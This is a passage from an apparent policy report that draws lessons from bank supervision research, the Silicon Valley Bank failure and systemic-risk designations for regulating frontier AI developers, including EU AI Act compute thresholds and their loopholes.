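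Eisenbach and colleagues reached a similar result using the district rankings, the examination calendar, and the workload at other banks in the same district, which pulls examiners away. A simple, well-rated bank with less than $10 billion in assets needs an examination only every two years, so its examination hours rise and fall on a schedule that has little to do with its health. Doubling a bank's hours cut its chance of severe stress (failure or a rating of 4 or 5) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the cut was about 8 points. Without these corrections, the effect almost disappeared.

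They also made a rough calculation of value for money. Raising the Federal Reserve's supervision budget by 1% would have cost $16 million in 2017 and reduced the average chance of failure by 0.012 percentage points. If bankruptcies destroy 12% of a bank's assets, and the banks hold $19 trillion, the expected saving is

0.00012 × 0.12 × $19 trillion ≈ $270 million

The answer is impressive but warrants caution, because almost all the failures in the data were of smaller banks, while a few very large banks hold much of the $19 trillion.

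The best evidence of what happens without supervisors comes from an office relocation. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders, also called thrifts) in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the body's supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained, and they divided between them a territory of 550,000 square miles with almost 500 lenders.

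The rules stayed the same, and the move had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition. By the end of 1985, thrifts in the district had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere. Many had so little capital that modest losses on these investments could have ruined them. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. Early in 1986, about 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts arrived for six weeks of inspections, and the build-up of risk stopped. Many of the thrifts later failed, and these failures cost the public insurance fund more than comparable ones elsewhere, partly because supervisors had been slow to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

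The Little Rock case shows that rules alone did not restrain these lenders. It is weaker evidence that adding a twentieth examiner to a team of nineteen would help, because it compared ordinary supervision with almost none. No study has isolated the effect of a full dedicated team at a bank like JPMorgan, because every such bank has one. All these studies are also about lending, where examiners know what a bad loan looks like. A supervisor of AI developers would know less about which practices lead to disaster, so each hour of supervision might achieve less.

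### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, but it still failed. The bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits, most of which were above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure, which the Federal Reserve published that April.

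The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The growth moved the company from the Federal Reserve's supervisory group for regional banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets into a group for larger banks, which was still below the top group. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institutions*, a web page archived in December 2020, described banks with at least $100 billion in assets outside the top group as not systemically important and not subject to the full range of rules for the largest firms.

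| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The company moves from the regional group to the large-bank group |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on its management of liquidity (access to cash) |
| May 2022 | Three more findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | First rating under the large-bank system; governance and controls rated deficient |
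| November 2022 | Supervisors plan a downgrade for interest-rate risk, but do not complete it in time |
| March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 supervisory findings open, about three times as many as its peers |

A finding is a confidential order to a bank to fix a weakness, usually by a set date. Hirtle and colleagues explain that if the bank does too little, supervisors can escalate to public enforcement, fines, or limits on growth and dividends. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors escalated too slowly. They took eighteen months to give the company its first rating after it moved to the large-bank group, and they still rated its management satisfactory through 2021. In August 2022 they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that would have required improvements, but the bank failed before they finished it.

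Barr partly blamed the size categories. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had relaxed requirements for banks of this size. The review estimated that under the older rules, the company would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Because of the transition periods, it would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion. Barr also argued that a change in supervisory policy had slowed staff, who felt they needed more evidence before acting.

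Some independent evidence supports this view. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) compared 91 bank holding companies before and after the 2018 law. They found that large banks that gained relief took more risk, while their profits rose and their compliance costs fell. But the data end in early 2020, before most of Silicon Valley Bank's growth.

Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, disagreed with Barr's diagnosis, as did Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules. Bowman argued that supervisors already had the powers they needed but had failed to use them against two long-familiar risks, rising interest rates and depositors who could withdraw their money all at once. A stricter category might not have helped with rising rates, since the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario in 2022 assumed very low ones. The Federal Reserve's inspector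 general faulted both the categories and the people in a September 2023 report, which concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, that the handover between groups had been ineffective, and that examiners should have looked harder at interest-rate risk.

The categories explain fairly well why a full team arrived late, but not why a bank with 31 open findings could still carry on much as before. An AI supervisor could repeat both mistakes. If it assigned teams by revenue, it would assign none to Developer B, which has no revenue. If B then began to sell its model, its revenue might pass the threshold within months, and a new team might need a year to understand the company.

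After Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, the Federal Reserve adopted the other side of the argument as policy. That November it published principles instructing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. It also changed its rating system so that a large bank could count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three. Silicon Valley Bank would have qualified with its August 2022 ratings. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

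Some of this is a sensible response to the failure, since examiners had written a great many findings about governance and too few about the bonds. But the research on hours gives reason to worry about the cuts, unless the remaining staff spend their time much better. Columbia University's school of public policy summarised studies showing that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner and that earlier intervention lowers the cost of failures, though it also tightens credit. In the same slides, prepared for a February 2026 conference, the school urged reformers to take these findings into account (Columbia SIPA, 2026).

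### Capture and its remedies

Officials who spend years with one company may start to serve its interests, which is called regulatory capture. It can happen through money, as when an examiner hopes for a job at the bank they supervise, or through familiarity, as when examiners start to think like bankers. Supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because officials use discretion and work in private, so outsiders rarely learn what they let pass. Dedicating a team to one company adds to the risk because the team is in daily contact with it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, studied the New York Fed at its request and found examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up.

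The usual remedy is rotation. The Federal Reserve requires the heads of its dedicated teams to move at least every five years, and the New York Fed applies the limit to all team members. The heads of its teams stayed an average of only 2.3 years, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. That may be too short to learn a company as complicated as Citigroup, and rotation would be harder still for an AI supervisor with only a handful of companies to rotate staff among.

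No one seems to have tested directly whether rotation prevents capture. The nearest evidence comes from smaller American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found that federal examiners gave persistently stricter ratings than state examiners. A second supervisor can therefore expose a lenient one. But Kandrac and Schlusche note that banks responded by putting off corrective action until the stricter examiners' turn. Letting firms choose between supervisors is riskier. Rezende (2011), also cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found that banks that switched between national and state charters typically received a better rating from their new supervisor.

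Supervisors have also tried moving examiners away from the banks they oversee. The New York Fed's teams once had offices inside the banks and spent about 90% of their hours there. By 2014 the figure was about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building, partly to make them more independent. Two studies of American regulators that closed local offices suggest that distance can weaken supervision, because nearby examiners learn things that do not appear in reports. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that banks affected by the closures paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found larger loan losses and more failures among such banks in 2008–09. Closing a regional office is a bigger change than moving a team across Manhattan,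 though, so the New York move may have done little harm.

Higher pay is supposed to make industry jobs less tempting to examiners. American financial regulators can already pay more than most federal agencies, and the law makes senior examiners wait a year before they join a bank they supervised. Even so, Eisenbach and colleagues cite research by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) showing that staff leave for the private sector in booms, just when risks tend to build up. The same research found that more examiners left for the industry during periods of strict enforcement. This suggests that banks hired them for their expertise, and casts some doubt on the idea that banks use jobs to reward leniency. Higher pay may therefore do more to retain experienced examiners than to prevent leniency.

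Outside review has slightly more evidence behind it. Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Board Announces Implementation of Several Recommendations to Enhance Supervision* (2015) summarises a review of the Federal Reserve's large-bank supervision, which found inconsistent practices between regional banks and no formal process for staff to raise a dissenting view. Without one, a junior examiner who thinks the team has become too lenient has no obvious place to take that concern. In the inspection drive of 1986, the visiting staff knew nothing about the individual lenders, yet Kandrac and Schlusche report that enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year and that staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Newcomers with no ties to a company can evidently find a great deal, although almost anyone would have in that district, where there had been hardly any inspections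 for two years.

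## When do financial regulators target activities instead of firms?

A supervisory team that follows one company can see how its businesses fit together, but it may miss a risky practice that has spread across a market. Regulators decided long ago to supervise banks as firms. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have argued over whether to do the same for insurers, fund managers and technology groups or to write rules for the risky activity, whoever carries it out. American policy on this question has changed direction three times.

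### What a rule constrains

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, distinguish the two approaches in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. They classify a rule by what officials look at when deciding how strict to make it. For an activity-based rule, such as a cap on the size of a home loan relative to the value of the house, officials look at one activity alone. For an entity-based rule, they look at several parts of a firm's business together. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it relates how the bank funds itself to the riskiness of its lending.

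Under this definition, a loan cap that covers only banks is still an activity rule, but borrowers can avoid it by going to a lender that is not a bank.

The economists favour rules on an activity when it can break down even if the firms performing it do not fail, and when officials can also make it safe regardless of what else those firms do. If the danger comes from a firm's failure, or from the way its activities combine, they favour rules on the firm. They define failure as any disruption to a firm that threatens financial stability, so even a solvent firm can fail in this sense.

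Trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) meets both conditions fairly well. Traders post collateral, called margin, and the amount rises when prices swing. Each demand for margin protects the firm that makes it. But Borio and colleagues point out that when markets fell in March 2020, firms protecting their own cash strained the whole activity. An examiner at any one of those firms would have found it behaving prudently. A better rule would vary margin with overall market conditions, regardless of any trader's balance sheet.

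The insurer American International Group (AIG), which the US government rescued in 2008, shows why regulators sometimes need to examine a whole firm rather than a single activity. Besides selling insurance, AIG lent out securities and sold credit default swaps, which are promises to pay if a borrower defaults. Either business could suddenly require a lot of cash. Suppose a group like AIG has $10 billion in cash, and in a bad month its swaps and its securities lending could each require $7 billion. An official who examined only one of these businesses would conclude that the group had enough cash, even though the two together could leave it $4 billion short.

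A strict rule on swaps would probably have made AIG much safer, so AIG is not a pure case for regulating firms. Borio and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rule where possible, such as loan caps together with bank capital requirements. But they think rules on firms have to be at the core of financial regulation, because the main dangers in finance come from combinations of activities. A bank can suffer a run because it uses deposits to make long loans. A company that kept all its deposits in cash could not, and neither could one that made 25-year loans with money it had borrowed for 25 years.

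### The Oversight Council and MetLife

AIG, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were not banks, and nobody effectively supervised any of them as a whole. In 2010 Congress responded by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision by designating it as systemically important, which requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. It can designate a company if either the company's financial distress or the nature, scale or mix of its activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

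The Council has designated four companies, and none of them is still on the list.

| Company | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | 2013 | The Council removed it in 2017. Assets had fallen from $1,048bn in 2007 to $498bn in 2016, mostly through sales before the designation |
| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | 2013 | The Council removed it in 2016, after the company had shed $272bn in assets since 2012 |
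| Prudential, an insurer | 2013 | The Council removed it in 2018, although the company had grown |
| MetLife, an insurer | 2014 | A federal court overturned it in 2016 |

The figures come from the Congressional Research Service analysts Labonte and Webel (2018), in *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* GE Capital is the strongest case for designation, since it shrank and simplified itself until the Council released it. Prudential's release is harder to explain. The Council found no significant fall in the market's exposure to Prudential, and based its decision on the company's lower borrowing, its smaller dealings with the largest banks and changes in state regulation. The fund managers BlackRock and Pimco avoided designation altogether after lobbying the heads of the agencies hard, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, FSOC Is Now in Retreat*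 (2018).

MetLife's case shows what a regulator has to prove when it singles out a firm. Over about a year, the company met the Financial Stability Oversight Council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council still voted 9–1 to designate it, on the ground that its distress could threaten the financial system. After MetLife sued, *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015), a brief by law and finance professors, argued that courts had to defer to the Council and that the designation easily met the legal standard.

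The judge disagreed. In the March 2016 ruling, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found three faults:

- The Council's own guidance promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. For MetLife it assumed the distress and studied only the effects, while denying that it had changed its approach.
- The guidance defined a threat as something severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. The Council added up what others had at stake in MetLife, including $30.6 billion of one kind of security, but never estimated what they would lose. Nor would it subtract $48.7 billion for collateral.
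- The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, even though the company argued that the expense could itself make distress more likely.

The Council had measured impact and left out likelihood, roughly as the Basel formula does for banks. That method is defensible, but the Council had committed itself to a different one. Collyer also observed that an analysis of MetLife's connections would have suited the law's other ground, the mix of its activities, which the Council had not invoked. The ruling therefore did not establish that MetLife was safe or that designating firms was a mistake. American Banker's *FSOC shouldn't be shocked a judge slammed SIFI process* reports that the government accused the court of contradicting the lessons of the financial crisis. The government appealed, but the new administration dropped the appeal after the 2016 election, so no higher court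 settled the question.

### Three reversals

Companies also complained that undesignated rivals could keep selling the same products without the extra costs of designation. In December 2019 the Council addressed this complaint in new guidance. It would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and would designate a company only if that failed. Before designating a company, it would weigh the costs against the benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. In November 2023, under another administration, the Council dropped all three commitments so that it could respond to a threat wherever it arose. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the guidance has changed with administrations.

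The 2023 guidance, still in force throughout 2025, made designation easier, but the Council designated no companies under it. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose returning to the 2019 approach (FSOC, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, 2026). The proposal would also raise the threshold from a threat that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to one that could severely damage the economy. A company under review would first get a chance to fix the problem, normally within 180 days. The Council would assess the likelihood of distress but, because failures are hard to predict, would not have to find distress reasonably likely. In July 2026 the Council was still working to finalise the new guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and an account of its September meeting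 does not mention it.

Starting with activities treats competitors alike and draws on regulators who already know the market, but the Council cannot impose an activity rule on anyone. It can publicly recommend one to the responsible agency, which may decline, and if no agency is responsible it can report the gap to Congress. Designation is the only one of these tools that binds a company. An activities-first policy therefore depends on some other body having both the authority and the will to act. No regulator had both for AIG's swaps in 2008.

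### Why insurers came off the international list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a yearly list of systemically important banks and used to publish one for insurers. In November 2017 it decided not to publish a new list of insurers. It suspended the list from the beginning of 2020 and ended it permanently in 2022. The FSB (2025) reaffirmed the decision to end it after a review.

The *Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk* (2018), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), proposed treating insurers' collective activities as a source of systemic risk in their own right. If forty medium-sized insurers hold the same kind of corporate bond and all sell after a downgrade, they can drive down its price, even though none of them is large enough to be designated systemically important. The IAIS also wanted to move away from what Asia Insurance Review describes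 as a "binary approach", in which a few designated insurers faced extra measures and the rest faced none.

Supervising a list of named firms also suits insurance less well than banking. Labonte and Webel explain that bank depositors can withdraw their money at any time, whereas insurers sell far fewer products that customers can redeem on demand. Size is therefore a poorer guide to the danger an insurer poses than to the danger a bank poses.

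The replacement, called the Holistic Framework, has three parts, according to BIS's *The Holistic Framework* (2020): standards for supervisors, a yearly global monitoring exercise, and checks on whether countries apply the standards. Insurers' trade bodies had pressed for this kind of change. In IAIS's *Compiled Comments on Revisions related to the Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk* (2019), the Global Federation of Insurance Associations welcomed the move away from judging entities but asked for changes to the details.

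Supervisors still collect data from individual insurers, and they look for risk building up in any one of them as well as for trends across the sector. The FSB can still publicly identify an insurer as systemically important, and it publishes a separate list of insurers whose home authorities plan for their failure. Supervisors dropped the automatic link between being listed as systemically important and facing extra rules, but they still collect most of the information that the old list required.

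### Technology groups in finance

Large technology companies offered financial services, but finance was a small part of their business. Many in the financial industry wanted regulators to follow the principle "same activity, same regulation", so that a technology group offering payments would face the same payment rules as a bank. Carstens, Claessens and colleagues explain in *Regulating big techs in finance* that existing law already worked largely this way, because companies needed a licence for each kind of service.

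Borio and colleagues agree that activity rules are the natural starting point, but expect them to fall short. A technology group runs many services on shared systems, so one breakdown could disrupt several of them at once. It can also use data from its shops, search engine or social network to win customers for its loans, and may dominate a market within a few years. A rule that covers only lending would not address either problem.

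They also dispute that activity rules are even-handed. If one company handles most of a country's payments, an outage there does far more harm than an outage at a small rival. A payment rule designed to protect the whole system should therefore be stricter for the dominant company, even though both carry out the same activity.

Regulators at the BIS went on to argue for rules on the whole group. Fernando Restoy, who chaired its Financial Stability Institute, called for relying more on entity-based rules, particularly on competition and on keeping services running, in a paper that Finadium's *FSI targets bigtechs with call for "entity-based" regulation* summarises. Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, described three ways to move towards such rules, according to Finextra's *BIS boss says Big Tech financial rules are not fit for purpose*. The bluntest was to bar technology groups from regulated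 finance. Another was to make them put their financial services into a separate company, fenced off from the rest. Insurance Journal's *Rethink Needed on How to Regulate Big Tech in Finance Services* (2023) reports that Carstens supported this option in a 2023 speech. The most ambitious was to let the businesses stay together and regulate the group as a whole.

Fencing off is the easiest of these to supervise, because officials can apply ordinary financial rules to the separate company and leave the group's shops and search engines alone. It works only if trouble in the parent cannot make the subsidiary fail. Borio and colleagues also warn that a strict fence, especially one that stops data from passing between businesses, could destroy what made the group's services attractive. Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper* describes a later working paper in which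 other BIS researchers were more content with activity rules as a starting point.

American regulators have since used versions of both approaches. Under a 2025 law, only approved issuers may create payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against ordinary money. One regulator's proposed rules confined those issuers to creating and redeeming the tokens, managing the reserves and closely related work, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). Restricting a firm to one activity largely removes the need to choose between the two kinds of rule. Bank regulators look at the provider itself when they oversee the few technology companies that run the core software of small American banks. In September 2026 they said they would consider how open each provider is with its customers, how hard its contracts make it to leave, and whether it maintains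 its technology when deciding how much attention to give it, according to Mondaq's *Agencies Propose Revisions To Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*.

### Conditions for each approach

The BIS economists' two conditions concern where harm comes from. The American and insurance cases add practical conditions about who can act and what they can prove. None of these conditions depends on capital or deposits, so officials can apply them to other industries, including AI.

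| Question | Rules on the activity work if | Rules on the firm work if |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the harm start? | The activity can do harm while every firm involved is sound | A firm's failure or disruption, or its mix of activities, does the harm |
| What must officials examine to set a safe limit? | The activity alone | Several parts of the firm together |
| Who could cause the harm? | Many firms doing much the same thing | A few firms that officials can identify in advance |
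| Who has authority? | Some body can bind everyone who carries out the activity | Some body can inspect and bind the whole group |
| What must officials be able to show? | A definition of the activity that firms cannot easily sidestep | How trouble at this firm would harm others, and why supervision is worth its cost |

An industry may need both activity rules and firm rules because it can cause different kinds of harm. Mortgage lending calls for a loan cap, which is an activity rule, because many lenders can make the same mistake. It also calls for capital requirements, which apply to the firm, because a single large lender can fail. In other cases, the harm may come from a combination of activities inside one firm, while each agency with legal power oversees only one activity. More activity rules will not close that gap, so legislators would have to give an agency authority over the whole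 firm.

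## What does supervision by model catch and miss?

AI regulation can target the model, a unit that finance lacks and that is neither a firm nor an activity. One company makes a model, but anyone with a copy can use it, so its dangers can pass from one owner to the next. Most legislators who wanted to regulate the most advanced models used training compute to identify them. Compute is an easy way to identify early who is working at the frontier, but it is much less reliable for identifying which models are dangerous.

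### Why compute became the usual trigger

Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many language models:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9×10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

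Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict their data more accurately, a pattern described by scaling laws, and more accurate models tend to be more skilled. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that risk rises too, because some skills are dangerous in the wrong hands and because people rely more heavily on capable models. They also point to practical advantages. The owner of a data centre can confirm how much compute a developer used without learning the developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to avoid a threshold usually gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

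Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. Regulators would then use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures risk, and they accept that test results track risk better, but a model cannot be tested before it exists. The compute filter is similar to the European Central Bank's size threshold for banks.

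### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act uses compute as a filter of this kind. The Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold, which can be before training begins.

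A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply the evidence. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which benchmark results or forecasts might show. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. The provider's duties apply while the Commission decides. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the standard rises as those models improve, so a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP should become easier to exempt over time.

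The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. This power addresses the objection that a small model can match a large one, and it resembles the European Central Bank's power to take over supervising a smaller bank. It works only if the Commission or its scientific panel notices the model. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk.

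Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They also submit a safety framework and a report on the model under the Act's voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

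All three invented developers have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If Developers A and C offer theirs in the EU, both have the full set of duties. C's open weights do not exempt it, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. Developer B's model took four times as much compute as C's, but B probably has no duties, because the rules apply to models on the EU market and B has put nothing on any market. The Commission treats internal use as equivalent to a release only if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

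### When does a changed model become a new one?

A supervisor who tests every new model has to decide what counts as new, because developers change their models constantly. They train models further on specialised data (fine-tuning), compress them, merge them, and teach small ones to imitate large ones. The Commission dates a model from its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. It treats anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as a change to the same model.

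The Commission's 2025 consultation draft had a stricter rule, which would have treated a developer's modified version of its own model as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains. The final version applies this one-third test only to other companies that modify the model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

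The final rule helps supervisors because the duty to assess risk continues throughout a model's life, so a developer cannot escape it by calling an upgrade minor. But if a developer sold three generations of a product from one pre-training run, each much better at hacking than the last, the Commission would record only one model and one notification. The developer would largely decide when a change was important enough to repeat the full set of tests.

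The one-third test has a different weakness, which is that it could miss dangerous changes made by the 300 small companies that build on Developer C's weights. C used 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so one of those companies would have to use about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP on its changes to meet the test, enough to occupy 10,000 H100 chips for more than five weeks. Almost none of them would come close, and the Commission itself expects few modifications to meet the test at present. But a company could make the model far more dangerous with a tiny fraction of that compute, by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission could still pursue such a company if it found out, because the test is only indicative and the underlying criterion is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

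### What the count leaves out

Whether a law covers a model can depend on which training compute is counted. The model with 100 billion parameters took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, just under the EU threshold. Suppose its developer then uses 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning. The Commission counts both stages, so the total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP and the model is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which leaves it below. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would take a middle course, counting the original run and any later "substantial modification".

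Heim and Koessler argue that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it, and that scaling laws describe only pre-training. The first argument holds only while fine-tuning uses relatively little compute. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, a large effect for a regulator to ignore. The Commission's broader count seems safer, though imprecise. Providers may be wrong by up to 30% of their reported estimate, so one that reported 9×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17×10²⁵.

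The broader count includes the compute a developer used to generate private training data, even for samples it discarded. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, the technique of teaching a small model to imitate a large one. A developer could therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

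*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute several such techniques save and proposes ways to correct for them.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance rises by about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
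| Reusing an older model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 10 times the training compute | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Expanding a trained model by adding parameters | Saves 20–76% of the training compute | Allow for that saving |
| Using more compute each time the model answers | 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 100 times more in training | Take this compute into account too |

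The correction for reuse could multiply a distilled model's training compute by ten, from 2×10²⁴ to 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring it within the EU's rules. The corrections would catch some models that now escape, but they replace a measurement with an estimate, and compute was chosen mainly because it is easy to measure. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that their figures come from experiments not designed for this purpose, so a developer could reasonably question why the factor was ten rather than three.

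The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for compute thresholds. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they tend to do better the longer they reason. On these estimates, a developer that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training could get similar results from a model trained with 10²⁴ by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer. That model would be well under every threshold in this section that is meant to identify advanced models. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training compute could be cut even further, by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, by using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer.

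Extra reasoning is expensive, which limits the danger to some extent. No company could afford to serve 500 million users with that much reasoning, but a developer that wanted a few dozen very good answers for itself might pay for it, and so might someone who stole the model. Correcting the training count cannot fix this, because whoever runs the model decides how much it reasons, and the training records don't show that.

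Models that work together raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer has two models that each took 6×10²⁴ FLOP to train. If it merges their weights into one model, the Commission adds the two figures, and the merged model passes the threshold. If it keeps them separate and has them divide up a task and check each other's work, each stays below the threshold, even if the pair is more capable than the merged model would be. A threshold for single models cannot capture this. Adding up the compute of every model in a system would also make little sense, because a hundred copies of one weak model could then pass the threshold without being a frontier system.

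### Thresholds that age

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none was known to have passed 10²⁶. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

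Heim and Koessler report that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the largest runs would pass a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years after passing one of 10²⁵. Each extra model also takes up examiners' time. If a thorough test took four examiners three months, a supervisor with eight examiners could test eight models a year, and would need almost four years to test the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expects above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027.

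Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would then need about 1.1×10²⁵ in 2026. A supervisor who had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ in the meantime would miss a model just as capable as the ones that originally caused concern. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and rise if the models it covers turn out to be fairly harmless or if it brings in too many small companies.

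According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have kept the law's reach from shrinking as training improved. After companies objected, legislators replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted more and more large models as computing got cheaper.

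American export controls on supercomputers show how a threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, which left the controls ineffective for several years. Amending an American regulation ordinarily takes several months to several years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have also been less willing to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency needs clear permission from Congress to change a definition. The European Commission already has the power to adjust its threshold, so its slowness is harder to excuse.

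The same paper discusses a self-updating category. American chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official list as new, and regulates it more strictly for that reason. An AI law could likewise define frontier models as those regulators do not yet understand, and remove them from the category as knowledge improved. This fits the purpose better than any FLOP threshold. But somebody would have to decide when officials understood a model well enough, and until then officials would probably need compute or a similar measure to identify unfamiliar models.

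### Triggers based on capability

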